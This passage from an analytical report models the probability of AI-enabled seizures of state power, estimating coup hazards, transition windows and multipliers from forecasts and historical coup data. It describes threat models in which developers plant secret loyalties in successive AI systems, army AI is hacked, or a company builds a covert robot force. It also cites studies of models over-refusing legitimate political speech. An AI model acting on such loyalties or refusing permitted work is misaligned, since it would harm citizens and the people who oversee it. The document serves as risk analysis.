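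*Three types of intelligence explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) considers feedback loops in which AI accelerates its own development by improving chip technology as well as software, or the whole process, including chip production. These hardware feedback loops could occur even if software progress soon levels off. They might start more gradually and still become very fast, which would make the window long, with most of the change near its end.

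Other researchers think the transition could take decades. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, leaves open whether the transformation will take months or decades. For the slow case, it cites Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's idea of AI as a "normal technology", whose effects are no larger than those of the internet or smartphones and come slowly enough for societies to adapt. Daniel Kokotajlo's team at the AI Futures Project expects much faster change. But according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he thinks that AI frozen at its mid-2026 capabilities would still cause a transformation on the scale of the internet over 20 years. A 20-year window raises the base-case probability to 28%.

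Survey evidence for a slow transition is weaker than it looks. In a 2023 survey cited by the AI Futures Project, AI academics gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for machines able to do every occupation. Using this 69-year gap as W would give a probability of 68%. But machines that outperform humans at every task could presumably do every job, so much of the gap probably comes from the wording of the questions.

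In its latest forecasts, the AI Futures Project also assumes that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. Its *AI 2040* describes the project's preferred outcome, a US–Chinese agreement that postpones superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project gives something like this agreement a 5–20% chance. An analyst who thinks deliberate delay is at all likely should therefore use a longer W than the technical forecasts imply.

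### Keeping the start date apart from the duration

Subtracting one forecast date from another gives the wrong estimate of W. Lifland's median dates are about 2032 for automated coding, 2035 for expert-level AI and 2036 for superintelligence. The first two dates are three years apart, but Lifland's median for the time between them is 1.25 years. The dates for automated coding and superintelligence are four years apart, but the median time between them is two years.

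The discrepancy arises because the start date and the duration both have long tails. A late start or a long duration pushes back the end date, so the median end date falls later than the median start date plus the median duration. Subtracting the median start date from the median end date would give a four-year window, which doubles the base-case estimate from 3.2% for a two-year window to 6.4%.

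The start date can also change by years without affecting W. Kokotajlo's median for automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). For the full automation of AI research, Rodriguez and Cox (2026) report that his median is the end of 2028. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, puts the median for more than 99% automation in late 2032 in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). If the window opens when AI research reaches this level of automation and lasts five years, starting at the end of 2028 or in late 2032 gives the same 7.9% for the whole window.

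The two start dates give different probabilities when the question has a deadline, such as whether a seizure will occur between the start of 2029 and the end of 2033. With the earlier date, the entire window falls inside those five years, and the probability is 7.9%. With the later date, the period contains four years at the historical hazard and only the first year of the window, when the window's hazard is lowest, so the probability is 1.8%. A forecast "by 2033" can therefore differ more than fourfold from a forecast "over the transition", even with the same λ, m, W and f.

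Start date and duration may not be independent. In the *AI Futures Model*, early automation tends to go with a fast transition because some of the same parameters speed up both. Kokotajlo is unsure this is right. If automation came later, developers would have far more computing power by then, and the transition might be extremely fast.

### How the probability grows with W

With λ, m and f fixed, the cumulative hazard H is proportional to W. Each extra year adds 0.0165 in the base case. The probability, P = 1 − exp(−H), grows more slowly, and its elasticity measures how much more slowly: the percentage change in P for a 1% change in W. The derivative of P with respect to W is (H/W)·exp(−H). Multiplying it by W/P gives

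E = H·exp(−H) / (1 − exp(−H)) = H / (exp(H) − 1)

At H = 0.08, close to the base case, the elasticity is 0.96, so the probability is almost proportional to the length of the window. The elasticity falls to 0.58 at H = 1 and 0.16 at H = 3. At H = 3, a seizure is already so likely that extra years add little to the probability, an effect called saturation.

The length of the transition matters most, in proportional terms, for the countries where a seizure is least likely. Doubling the window squares the chance of getting through it without a seizure. In the base case, that chance falls from 92.1% over five years to 84.8% over ten, so the probability of a seizure nearly doubles, from 7.9% to 15.2%. For a coup-prone country with a λ of 3%, the chance of getting through falls from 44% to 19%, so the probability of a seizure rises by less than half, from 56% to 81%.

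These results hold f at 0.5, so AI's effect builds up more slowly in a longer window. Armies might instead adopt AI at the same pace however long the transition lasts. If the effect always took five years to build up and then stayed at its full level, a ten-year window would have an f of 0.75 and a probability of 20.7%, well over twice the five-year figure. An analyst who lengthens W therefore has to decide whether the build-up also takes longer.

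Because the probability is nearly proportional to W, the median is also a poor summary of W when W is uncertain. One simple distribution that fits Lifland's percentages has a 30% chance of a transition lasting half a year, 30% for two years, 20% for six years and 20% for fifteen. Its median is two years, which would give a probability of 3.2%. Averaging the probability over all four cases gives 7.5%, more than twice as much, and more than half of that comes from the fifteen-year case. Genewein and colleagues warn that mean and median forecasts of AI progress may be of little use for decisions when the uncertainty is this wide.

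When λ is 3%, the long tail of the distribution raises the average by only a limited amount, because the probability of a seizure levels off as it approaches 100%. The average over the four cases is 42%, compared with 56% for a single window of about five years, which is the mean length in the distribution.

### Whether a faster transition is a safer one

So far a short transition has looked safer simply because it is short. With m fixed at 10, cutting W from fifteen years to two reduces the probability from 21.9% to 3.2%. This would be an odd result if the fast transition contained all the same dangerous developments in a seventh of the time. To allow for that possibility, separate the historical part of the cumulative hazard from the part that AI adds:

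H = λW + λ(m − 1)Wf

In the base case, (m − 1)W is 9 × 5 = 45. Keeping it at 45 while W varies keeps the added risk constant, so that a shorter transition has a proportionally higher yearly addition:

| W | Probability with m = 10 | m when (m − 1)W = 45 | Probability with that m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 3.2% | 23.5 | 7.1% |
| 5 years | 7.9% | 10 | 7.9% |
| 10 years | 15.2% | 5.5 | 9.3% |
| 15 years | 21.9% | 4 | 10.6% |

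Most of the effect of W disappears. The remaining rise, from 7.1% to 10.6%, is the historical risk of thirteen more years, which the country would face anyway. Over the same fifteen years, the estimate is 10.6% for all four transitions if the hazard returns to its historical level when the window closes.

If W shrinks towards zero while (m − 1)W stays at 45, the probability approaches 6.5%. This limit represents a single moment at which somebody either seizes power or does not. Lifland describes a similar "lock-in moment" in a fast transition, when one or a few actors could take over if they chose. The calendar length of the window then doesn't matter, so an analyst who believes in such a moment should estimate the chance that someone exploits it successfully, without using W or m.

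Several mechanisms could make the yearly risk rise as the transition shortens. Davidson discusses the danger that each generation of AI systems builds a secret loyalty into the next. The opportunities to plant one depend on how many generations there are and who oversees their training, and a faster transition may fit just as many generations into fewer years. Speed can also widen the leader's advantage. Whoever automates AI research first gets a boost that rivals lack, and in Davidson's account a narrow lead could grow into a year in which only one project has the best systems. Davidson and colleagues expect an intelligence explosion driven by software alone to concentrate power in one country or company, and one that includes chip production to spread it more widely. Lifland points out that a close race between companies would leave more centres of power to check one another, though a government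 could still help the company it favours defeat the rest.

Institutions also need time to respond. Kokotajlo argues that people will keep thinking at their usual speed while AI systems think a hundred times faster, so social change will lag behind technical change even with AI advisers. Courts and legislatures are slow by design, and a two-year transition might not include a presidential election. *AI 2040* relies on this argument, claiming that slower progress gives rival companies and countries time to catch up and the public time to see what the developers are doing.

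But seizing power can itself take years. Davidson gives the example of Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy when Hugo Chávez came to power and lost its checks and balances over the next 10 to 20 years. A leader following that path could not finish in a two-year window unless AI greatly sped up politics as well as technology. The military routes depend on procurement, which may not speed up even if research does. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* treats the speed of AI progress and the speed of its adoption as separate questions, and reports that researchers disagree about how closely they are linked. A 15-year window also includes more new leaders, disputed elections and emergencies than a two-year one, and each gives some people a chance to seize power and others a chance to stop them.

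A slow transition does not guarantee a low m either. With other values at their base case, stretching the transition from five years to ten reduces the risk over the same ten years only if it brings m below 5.5. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that if a pause agreement broke down, developers might resume with ten or even a hundred times the computing power they would otherwise have had, and the transition would go faster than if nobody had paused. The plan therefore provides for destroying data centres built after the agreement. Without that provision, a country could go through a long window followed by a short one of the most dangerous kind.

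Compensation can be partial, or more than complete. A simple way to represent this is to set

m − 1 = 9 × (5/W)^c

where c is the strength of the compensation. At c = 0, m does not depend on W, and at c = 1 the added risk is the same for every W. At c = 0.5, the probability runs from 4.8% for two years to 14.9% for fifteen. At c = 1.5, the order reverses, with 10.7% for two years and 8.1% for fifteen, because the loss of time to respond outweighs the shorter exposure.

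The right value of c probably depends on the route to power. People who control the leading AI systems would need to take few steps outside the laboratory to seize power, and a fast transition would give everyone else less time to notice, so a c of 1 or more is reasonable. When an elected leader dismantles the constitution piece by piece, the speed depends on politics, so c should be closer to 0. An analyst who cannot separate the routes has some reason to choose a value in between, which also narrows the spread of results when all the inputs vary together.

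## The hazard multiplier: how much AI raises the risk

The hazard multiplier, m, has the least evidence behind it of the four inputs. No dataset contains an AI-enabled seizure, and Powell and Thyne's list would exclude some of these seizures even if they happened, such as an AI company's chief executive overthrowing a government with privately built drones. Any value of m therefore rests on judgement and analogy, including the base case's 10 and the multipliers that published forecasts imply.

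The choice of m has a large effect. With the other inputs at their base-case values, the probability of a seizure is 2.2% if m is 2, 7.9% if m is 10 and 32% if m is 50.

### More attempts or better odds

One way to test a proposed multiplier is to ask where the extra seizures would come from. Someone has to make an attempt, and the attempt has to succeed, so the baseline hazard is a product:

λ = r × s

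Here r is the number of attempts per year and s is the share that succeed. If AI multiplies r by one factor and s by another, m is the product of the two factors.

Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, similarly split the risk of catastrophic terrorism into attempt rate, success rate and severity. They judge that AI-assisted planning will probably raise both the number of attempts and the share that succeed, because plotters will need less knowledge of their own. The same reasoning applies to coups, but it doesn't give a number. Kempkey and colleagues judge only the direction of each change, and they warn readers not to infer that the effects are large.

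The historical success rate of coups limits how much AI could raise the risk by making attempts more likely to succeed. In Powell and Thyne's data for 1950 to 2010, 227 of 457 attempts succeeded, or 49.7%. If AI made every attempt succeed but the number of attempts stayed the same, the rate of successful coups would only double. A multiplier of 10 therefore requires at least five times as many attempts, or routes to power that have no precedent, and a multiplier of 50 requires at least 25 times as many. In the base-case country, a λ of 0.3% with even odds of success means one attempt about every 170 years. At m = 50, there would have to be an attempt about every seven years even if every one succeeded. Anyone who proposes a multiplier that high should be able to say who would make these attempts.

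The limit depends somewhat on which attempts are counted. Four of Europe's 12 attempts succeeded, so better odds of success could at most triple the European rate of successful attempts. Worldwide, 12 of 18 attempts succeeded from 2003 to 2010, so better odds could raise that rate by at most half.

A more serious problem is that these records cover only the plots that went ahead. *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* analyses a later version of the same data, with 491 attempts and 245 successes. It infers from the rarity of coups and their high success rate that plotters choose their moment carefully. If so, the plots that people considered and abandoned would have succeeded much less than half the time. A general in a mature democracy might have one chance in fifty of succeeding, and AI could improve those odds by far more than a factor of two. The improvement would appear in the data mainly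 as additional attempts. But plotters are not always so careful, since all 13 of Venezuela's attempts failed.

Baker, Eltokhy and Guo (2026), in *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change*, model the decision to join a coup. A participant gains b if the coup succeeds and loses k if it fails, so when the probability of success is p, joining is worthwhile if

p·b > (1 − p)·k, or p > k/(b + k)

If a participant would lose four times as much from failure as they would gain from success, joining is worthwhile only when the chance of success is above 80%. An AI tool that raised the odds from 40% to 75% would therefore lead nobody to join, while one that raised them to 85% would make joining worthwhile for everyone who shared that estimate. Participation could therefore jump abruptly as AI improves the odds. In the model, a coup succeeds if enough people join to overcome the regime's strength, and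 obedient military robots would add to the plotters' side without needing to be persuaded.

Baker and colleagues also point out that coup attempts have become less frequent over the decades, while their success rate has stayed comparatively stable. Large changes in the rate of successful coups have therefore come mainly from changes in how often coups are attempted. Successful coups per state were about thirteen times rarer in 2003–2010 than in the peak year of 1963, so a tenfold change has happened before, but it was a decrease and took four decades.

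The two factors can also move in opposite directions. *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état* presents the hypothesis that giving an army more resources makes its officers less willing to stage a coup but more capable of doing so. Advanced military AI could have the same effect.

New attempts might come from people who have never had the means to seize a state. Forethought suggests that many potential plotters would act only if they found themselves in a position to succeed. The number of attempts would then depend on how many company executives and officials AI puts in that position, and past military coups provide little evidence about such people.

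### Scaling the old risk or adding a new one

The working formula multiplies existing risk, so a country that is ten times as coup-prone as another before AI remains ten times as coup-prone afterwards.

Snell, Mohamed and colleagues adopt this view in *AI-amplified democratic backsliding*, a pilot index of 27 countries. They hold that a state's exposure depends largely on how many weaknesses it already has that AI could amplify, such as economic inequality or polarisation. Denmark ranks as the least exposed and China as the most, and the ten least exposed countries are all liberal democracies. The index is built on the assumption that existing weaknesses largely determine exposure, so its ranking is not evidence for that assumption. Of its 117 indicators, 88 measure the general health of democracy, and its design penalises authoritarian states more heavily. The index also leaves out AI systems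 within government that answer only to the head of state, which could threaten a healthy democracy too.

The alternative is to treat AI as opening a new route to power whose risk does not depend on history. If this route adds a to the yearly hazard, averaged over the window, the cumulative hazard is

H = (λ + a)W

The table compares the two forms over five years. Its last column combines them, with a smaller multiplier for the old routes and a smaller addition for the new one.

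| Baseline hazard, λ | Multiplicative: m = 10, f = 0.5 | Additive: a = 2% a year | Both: m = 3, f = 0.5, a = 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | 0.8% | 9.7% | 5.2% |
| 0.3% | 7.9% | 10.9% | 7.7% |
| 3% | 56% | 22% | 30% |

Raising λ from 0.03% to 0.3% increases the multiplicative result from 0.8% to 7.9%, but the additive result only from 9.7% to 10.9%, so the dispute over the American rate has little effect on the additive estimate. For the coup-prone country, the additive form gives a lower probability than the multiplicative form. With these values, the two forms give the same probability when λ is 0.44%.

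No single value of m can reproduce the additive column. With f at 0.5, m would have to be 134 for the safest of the three countries, 14 for the middle one and 2.3 for the most coup-prone.

Forethought's report divides AI-enabled coups in almost the same way. Some of the mechanisms it describes make conventional coups and democratic backsliding more likely. Job losses could cause turmoil. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would depend less on its citizens, as some oil-rich governments do now. Cheap AI labour would also let a leader use existing laws against opponents on a scale human staff could not manage. These mechanisms should do most damage where courts and legislatures are already weak, which supports modelling their effect as a multiplier. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson likewise says China and Russia face a very large risk of a further seizure by the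 executive, because their leaders have already completed at least half the steps.

The additive form suits coups that use military AI. Secret loyalties that a developer builds into an army's AI systems could work whether or not the country has had coups before. So could hacking those systems, especially if one company's AI designed most of them and they share vulnerabilities. A company might even build its own force in secret, using AI to design it and robots to manufacture it, and would then need no access to the army. When Davidson estimated the American risk on AXRP, he considered adding the risk from the company route to the risk from the government route.

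The new routes still depend partly on a country's institutions. In another of Forethought's scenarios, an army's AI systems obey one person because nobody settled what they should do when that person's orders conflict with the law. A strong legislature could insist that several officials approve such orders, and strong legislatures are part of why λ is low in some countries. But the United States has a low λ and many of the leading AI developers, so its value of a might be higher than that of a country with a worse history and no such companies.

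Both kinds of mechanism are plausible, so the combined form is the most defensible:

H = λW[1 + (m − 1)f] + aW

The multiplier here covers only the conventional routes, so it should be lower than one that covers every route. Keeping m at 10 and adding a 2% route would count some of the risk twice.

### Reasons to expect a large or a small effect

The argument for a large effect depends partly on how little force a coup needs. On AXRP, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which holds that soldiers mainly want to be on the winning side. A plotter therefore has to convince them that everyone else has already accepted the coup. Secret control of 10% of an army's AI systems could then be enough if the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis. Forethought adds that if most officers relied on the same AI adviser, whoever controlled it could tell them all at the same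 time that the coup had broad support.

Davidson also thinks that subverting a future army might prove too hard technically for a developer's AI, and that nobody can tell in advance. The army would have hundreds of specialised systems rather than identical robots running one model. The AI would have to keep all the important ones loyal or open to hacking while contractors reviewed the designs and the army looked for foreign sabotage.

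Other doubts come from research on how governments already use AI. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue that any system for predicting who is dangerous will flag innocent people and provoke a backlash if its threshold for suspicion is low, and miss real opponents if the threshold is high. Better technology doesn't remove the problem, because opponents are rare. If ten people in a million are real threats and the system is 99% accurate, it will catch about ten of them and flag some 10,000 innocent people. Citizens also change their behaviour to avoid detection, and local officials distort the data to please their superiors.

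This is a good argument against perfect control of a whole population, but a coup involves far fewer people. If ten of an army's 500 senior officers were disloyal to its leader, a system with the same 99% accuracy would catch nearly all of them and wrongly accuse about five others. A leader preparing to override the constitution could accept those errors. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI works much better on known individuals in controlled settings than on millions of strangers.

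Lian's later essay, *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* (2026), is closer to the coup case. According to the Journal of Democracy's summary, it argues that AI lets rulers see more, but they still need people to enforce their orders, and those people can shirk, defect or disobey. Forethought would agree that this is true now. The disagreement is over whether armies and police forces will replace most of those people with machines during the window. If they don't, the mechanism that most clearly supports a high m, or a large a, will be missing.

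The effect may also differ between types of government. Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, find that AI has neither perfected nor weakened control in established autocracies. Recorded protests in China have continued to rise despite the country's surveillance. They think AI helps rulers more in countries that are still becoming autocratic, where governments can now buy surveillance systems they could not have built. If they are right, m should be highest in weak democracies and partial autocracies, and using a single m for every country would hide this.

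All of this evidence concerns AI that helps governments watch and control people, so it applies most directly to incumbents who extend their own power, and much less to a company or a general who takes power from them. Surveillance that makes a self-coup easier could make a coup against the same leader harder.

### Whether AI could lower the risk

AI systems might refuse to help a plotter. In *PowerBench*, Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026) sent 24 language models requests from users who wanted to gain power at someone else's expense. The models refused 23.6% of the requests on average. They refused 13.8% when the gain would come at one person's expense and 41.3% when it would come at a whole society's. The requests named no methods and were set in workplaces and fiction, among other settings, as well as government, so the results show a general reluctance rather than how the models would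 respond to an actual coup plan.

Suppose refusals removed 41% of the help AI would otherwise give. The base-case multiplier would fall from 10 to about 6.3 (1 + 0.59 × 9), and the probability from 7.9% to 5.3%. Even this reduction is optimistic, because a plotter can choose the most compliant model. Across all the request types Martorell and colleagues tested, the most compliant model refused about 1% of requests and the least compliant about 35%.

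A plotter can also disguise the request. Hall's *The Dictatorship Eval* tested five leading models on requests based on the methods of past authoritarians. Some refused every direct request, while others complied with many. But all five nearly always complied when asked for routine changes to software that plainly served an authoritarian purpose. Hall also notes that such tests cannot show what a government official or company insider could do with special access. Forethought notes that employees of AI developers already use model versions with few safeguards, and these employees include some of the most likely plotters.

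Refusals of this kind can bring m down towards 1 but not below it, since they only withhold help that plotters did not have before AI. For m to fall below 1, AI has to make a seizure harder. This could happen if systems that reliably refuse illegal orders replaced soldiers who might join a coup. In a country where battalions have often followed their officers against the government, this would remove the usual means of taking power. Defenders could also use AI to find weaknesses in military and government networks before plotters did.

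Davidson suggests on AXRP that a centralised government AI project could reduce the danger if its designers set out to prevent coups. But he is comparing it with the present situation, in which AI companies face few constraints, so his suggestion supports a lower m than present policies would produce but does not show that m could be less than 1.

Refusals can also protect whoever is taking power, because opponents use AI too. In tests for the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), models refused 34% of requests for critical political material, such as flyers and poems, about restrictive jurisdictions, but 14% of those about permissive ones. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models and found that those from Chinese developers were more likely to refuse the same political request if it concerned China. These models were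 especially likely to refuse to help organise collective action, even peaceful action in support of the government. *Blind Refusal* (2026) documents models that refuse to help people get round rules that have lost their moral authority, as when a volunteer wants to disable a truck's tracking device to take water to refugees in a desert. If models treated a new ruler's decrees the same way, their refusals would weaken the civil resistance that has defeated some past coups.

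Multipliers below 1 therefore deserve some weight, but they can change the base-case result only a little. Without any AI effect, the five-year probability is 1.5%. If AI halves the hazard at full effect, with f still at 0.5, the probability falls to 1.1%.

### A range of multipliers instead of one

Uncertainty about m is lopsided because m cannot go below zero but has no upper limit. A lognormal distribution is a simple way to represent this, and it is symmetrical on a scale where each step multiplies m by the same amount. A lognormal with a median of 10, a 5% chance that m is below 2 and a 5% chance that it is above 50 has a mean of 16, because the high values lie much further from 10 than the low ones do.

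As with an uncertain W, the average probability across possible values of the hazard multiplier is higher than the probability at its median. With the other inputs at their base-case values, the average is 11.2%, compared with 7.9% at the median.

More than half of that average comes from the quarter of cases in which m is above about 19, and about a fifth comes from the 5% in which m is above 50. Whether the median should be 8 or 12 may therefore matter less than whether m could plausibly be 100. The calculation keeps W at five years, although a faster transition might come with a higher m.

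The possibility that AI lowers the hazard does little to offset this tail. If there is a one-in-five chance that AI halves the hazard, and the lognormal distribution applies otherwise, the median result drops to 6.0%, but the average is still 9.2%, higher than the estimate from fixing m at 10.

However, the tail is a poor substitute for the additive form. For a country with a λ of 0.03%, matching an addition of 2% a year requires an m of 134, and the lognormal distribution gives less than a 1% chance of a value that high. Averaged over that distribution, the probability for such a country is only 1.3%. If the analyst instead gives the additive form a one-in-three chance of being right, the average rises to 4.1%. For the safest democracies, the choice between a multiplicative and an additive form can matter more than the exact value of m.

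## Break assumptions: when the higher risk starts, how it rises and whether it ends

Two analysts can agree that λ is 0.3% a year, m is 10 and W is five years, and still reach probabilities more than three times apart because they disagree about when the break comes. One expects AI's full effect from the first day of the window, and the other expects no effect until the last year. They may also disagree about whether a break will happen at all, and about what the hazard will be after the window closes.

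### Four shapes for the same window

The working formula reduces the path of the hazard to the exposure fraction, the average over the window of g(t), the share of the AI effect in force at time t:

f = (1/W) ∫ g(t) dt, taken from 0 to W

This gives an f of 1 for a jump at the start and 0.5 for a straight-line rise. If the jump comes at the start of the fifth year, g is 0 for four years and 1 for one, so f is 0.2.

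An exponential rise takes a little more work. The hazard now grows by the same percentage every year, and to get from 0.3% to 3% in five years it has to grow by 58% a year. At time t it is λ·m^(t/W), and its average over the window is λ(m − 1)/ln(m). Setting that average equal to λ[1 + (m − 1)f] and solving for f gives

f = 1/ln(m) − 1/(m − 1)

which is 0.32 when m is 10.

| Shape | f | H over five years | Probability by the end of year two | Probability over five years |
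|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump at the start | 1 | 0.150 | 5.8% | 13.9% |
| Straight-line rise | 0.5 | 0.083 | 1.7% | 7.9% |
| Exponential rise | 0.32 | 0.059 | 1.0% | 5.7% |
| Jump in the final year only | 0.2 | 0.042 | 0.6% | 4.1% |

The probability over the whole window depends only on the average risk, but over a shorter period it also depends on how the risk is spread over time. By the end of year two, the four probabilities differ almost tenfold.

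In the exponential case, f depends on m. It falls from 0.44 when m is 2 to 0.24 when m is 50, because a steeper curve leaves more of the rise until the end. Changing m therefore means recalculating f. Raising m to 50 while keeping f at 0.32 gives a probability of 22%, whereas the correct f of 0.24 gives 17%.

Many realistic cases combine a delay with a gradual rise. If nothing happens for d years, and the effect then builds up in a straight line over r years and stays at its full level, then

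f = 1 − d/W − r/(2W)

provided that d + r is no longer than the window. In the base case, each year of delay takes 0.2 off f and about two and a half percentage points off the probability.

Which values to use depends on the route to power. For executives who already control the systems they would need, f might be close to 1. For a general who has to wait for military procurement, two years of delay and two of build-up would give an f of 0.4 and a probability of 6.7%. An exponential rise is reasonable if the risk follows AI capabilities and those capabilities are compounding, but the odds of a coup may not rise in step with them.

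Besides being simple, the straight line suits an analyst who expects a sudden jump but has no idea when it will come. If the effect arrives all at once, on a date equally likely to fall anywhere in the window, the average probability is 7.8%, almost exactly the result for a steady rise. The analyst can therefore use an f of 0.5.

The value of f also depends on when the window starts. Starting the base-case window two years earlier, before AI has any effect, lengthens W to seven years but lowers f to 0.36. The probability rises only to 8.5%, because the extra years add just the historical risk. Lengthening W without lowering f would give 10.9%.

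### The chance that no break comes

All four shapes assume that AI does raise the hazard eventually. It might not. Armies could keep humans in the positions that matter, or safeguards could arrive before anyone is able to exploit the technology. Let q be the probability that no break occurs and the historical hazard continues. The estimate is then a weighted average of two probabilities:

**P = q[1 − exp(−λW)] + (1 − q)[1 − exp(−λW(1 + (m − 1)f))]**

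With q at 50%, the base case becomes half of 1.5% plus half of 7.9%, or about 4.7%.

Coup forecasters already use a similar mixture. *Irregular Leadership Changes in 2014* (2014) uses split-population duration models, which separate countries that are at risk from those that effectively are not. It contrasts Sweden, where no sensible person would expect a military coup, with Egypt, where one might surprise nobody. The formula above instead separates two possible futures of one country, and the analyst does not know which will happen.

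Halving the AI effect is a simpler alternative to the mixture, but it gives a higher estimate in both cases here. The difference is small at low risks, where an f of 0.25 gives 4.8% with the shortcut and 4.7% with the mixture. For a country with a λ of 3%, the shortcut gives 39% and the mixture 35%. The mixture is lower because saturation limits how far a very high hazard in one future can make up for the low hazard in the other.

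The same approach works if AI adds a new route to power instead of multiplying the old risk. For a very safe democracy, with a λ of 0.03% and an added hazard of 2% a year, a 50% chance that the route never opens cuts the five-year probability from 9.7% to 4.9%. In either form, an analyst can count the same doubt twice. Someone whose distribution for m includes values near 1 has already allowed for the chance that AI makes little difference, and should set q lower than someone who uses a single value of m.

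A few years without a seizure would be only weak evidence against a break. Suppose an analyst starts with q, the probability of no break, at 50%, and the country has no seizure during the window. The chance of that outcome was 98.5% without a break and 92.1% with one, so by Bayes' rule q rises only to 52%. If 20 similar countries with independent risks all had no seizure, q would rise to 79%. Because seizures are rare, evidence about whether a break has occurred has to come from many countries or many years.

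### Past breaks in political risk

Coup rates have shifted sharply before. *African coups in the COVID-19 era* (Chin and Kirkpatrick, 2023) measures the share of African states that had at least one coup attempt in the previous two years. That share peaked at nearly 30% in the 1960s, fell to under 2% in 2018 and rose to 13% by the end of 2022.

Those multiples compare peaks with troughs, and averages over longer periods change much less. In the same data, Africa had between 16 and 26 successful coups in every decade from the 1960s to the 1990s, but eight in the 2000s and ten in the 2010s, a fall by a factor of two or three. The rate then slightly more than doubled, from 1.0 a year in the 2010s to 2.3 a year from 2020 to 2022, when there were seven. The base case assumes that AI multiplies the hazard by ten within five years. If that increase lasted, it would be much larger than either of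 these changes.

Even the recent rise is less certain than it looks. If the true rate had been constant from 2010 to 2022, there would be a 7.5% chance that at least seven of the 17 successful coups fell in the last three years. The evidence for a rise is weaker than that figure suggests, because people chose 2020 as the starting point after seeing the coups. Later seizures, such as the 2023 coup in Niger, strengthen it. The worldwide count also jumped, at least briefly. According to Axios' *Coups are making a comeback* (2022), no year from 2015 to 2020 had more than two successful coups, but 2021 had five, the most since 1999. Chin and Kirkpatrick find that nearly all of the increase was in Africa, while Latin America and the Middle East stayed at historically low levels.

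Researchers can use a change-point model to date a break instead of choosing the year by eye. The model assumes a constant rate within each of several periods and estimates both the rates and the boundaries between periods. The Bayesian version gives a probability for each possible date, which also shows how uncertain the timing of the break is.

Djuve, Knutsen and Wig (2018), in *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution*, applied this method to more than 1,900 political regimes between 1789 and 2016. They tried two to five breaks and found that four fitted best, in 1798, 1881, 1913 and 1995. Breakdowns were frequent from 1798 to 1881 and from 1913 to 1995. They were much rarer from 1881 to 1913, when 1% to 5% of regimes fell in a typical year, and they have also been rarer since 1995.

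Djuve and colleagues found different break dates for different kinds of breakdown. The 1995 break fits the usual account of the end of the Cold War, but it did not appear when they looked at coups alone. Coups instead rose just after 1960 and fell just after 1980, a decade before the Soviet Union collapsed. For breakdowns caused by popular uprisings, the breaks came around 1848 and 1917. The rise in coups around 1960 may partly reflect the sample, which includes colonies before independence, when few had their own government that officers could overthrow.

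Goemans and Marinov (2011), in *Electoral Reversals*, put the break at 1990 instead. They chose the year on historical grounds, because Western governments began promoting elections abroad once they no longer had to compete with the Soviet Union. Their main evidence is that most successful plotters before 1990 kept power for themselves, whereas afterwards 74% of coups led to competitive elections within five years. This is a break in the consequences of coups, which can have a different date from a break in their frequency.

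Some researchers see no break. Baker and colleagues fit a smooth curve to coup attempts from 1950 to 2021 and describe the frequency as relatively stable, with a modest decline in recent decades. When their model includes only a time trend, the estimates imply that the yearly chance of an attempt in an average country fell from about 9.9% to 5.6% over those 71 years. A smooth curve blurs any sudden change. Powell and Thyne's graph, which shows a peak in the mid-1960s and smaller bulges in the mid-1970s and early 1990s, does the same because it plots a five-year moving average, which would turn an overnight jump into a five-year slope.

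Official dates can mislead too. *Double Standards* (2021) studies American drone strikes in Pakistan under a stricter targeting policy, which the Obama administration phased in during the 18 to 30 months before announcing it. To check when practice changed, the study specified in advance that there would be three break dates, then looked for the ones that left the smallest squared errors around its fitted trend lines. Similarly, the hazard from an army's adoption of AI might change when a few units start to depend on the systems, long before the defence ministry declares them operational. It might change even earlier if plotters hurry to act before new controls take effect.

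A worldwide break also need not apply to every country. Thailand had around twenty coups between 1932 and 2014, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *Are Military Coups Going Out of Style?*. Three of them, in 1991, 2006 and 2014, came after the supposed turning point.

### After the window

A five-year estimate can ignore what happens in year six, but a 20-year estimate cannot. Let k be the multiplier that applies after the window closes. Measured from the start of the window, the cumulative hazard over 20 years is

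H = λW[1 + (m − 1)f] + λk(20 − W)

In the base case the window contributes 0.0825, and the remaining 15 years contribute 0.045 for each unit of k.

| Hazard after the window | Probability over 20 years |
|---|---|
| Falls to a tenth of its old level (k = 0.1) | 8.3% |
| Returns to its old level (k = 1) | 12% |
| Starts ten times higher, and the excess halves every five years | 26% |
| Stays ten times higher (k = 10) | 41% |

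With no AI effect, the 20-year probability would be 5.8%. Even the best safeguards imaginable after the window could lower the 12% by only four percentage points, because they couldn't remove the risk already incurred during the window. A permanently raised hazard would add 29 points. Whether the higher hazard lasts also matters more than how it rises. Moving the jump from the start of the window to its final year lowers the 20-year probability from 18% to 8% if the hazard then returns to its old level, but only from 45% to 39% if the higher hazard lasts.

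The choice of k depends partly on how the analyst defined the window. If the window closes when effective safeguards arrive, the definition almost implies a k of about 1. If it closes when AI reaches superintelligence, there is no reason for the risk to fall then, and a k of 10 may be the natural starting point. The technology will still exist, and once an army has replaced its soldiers with machines, it will be hard to restore the protection that came from soldiers refusing to take part.

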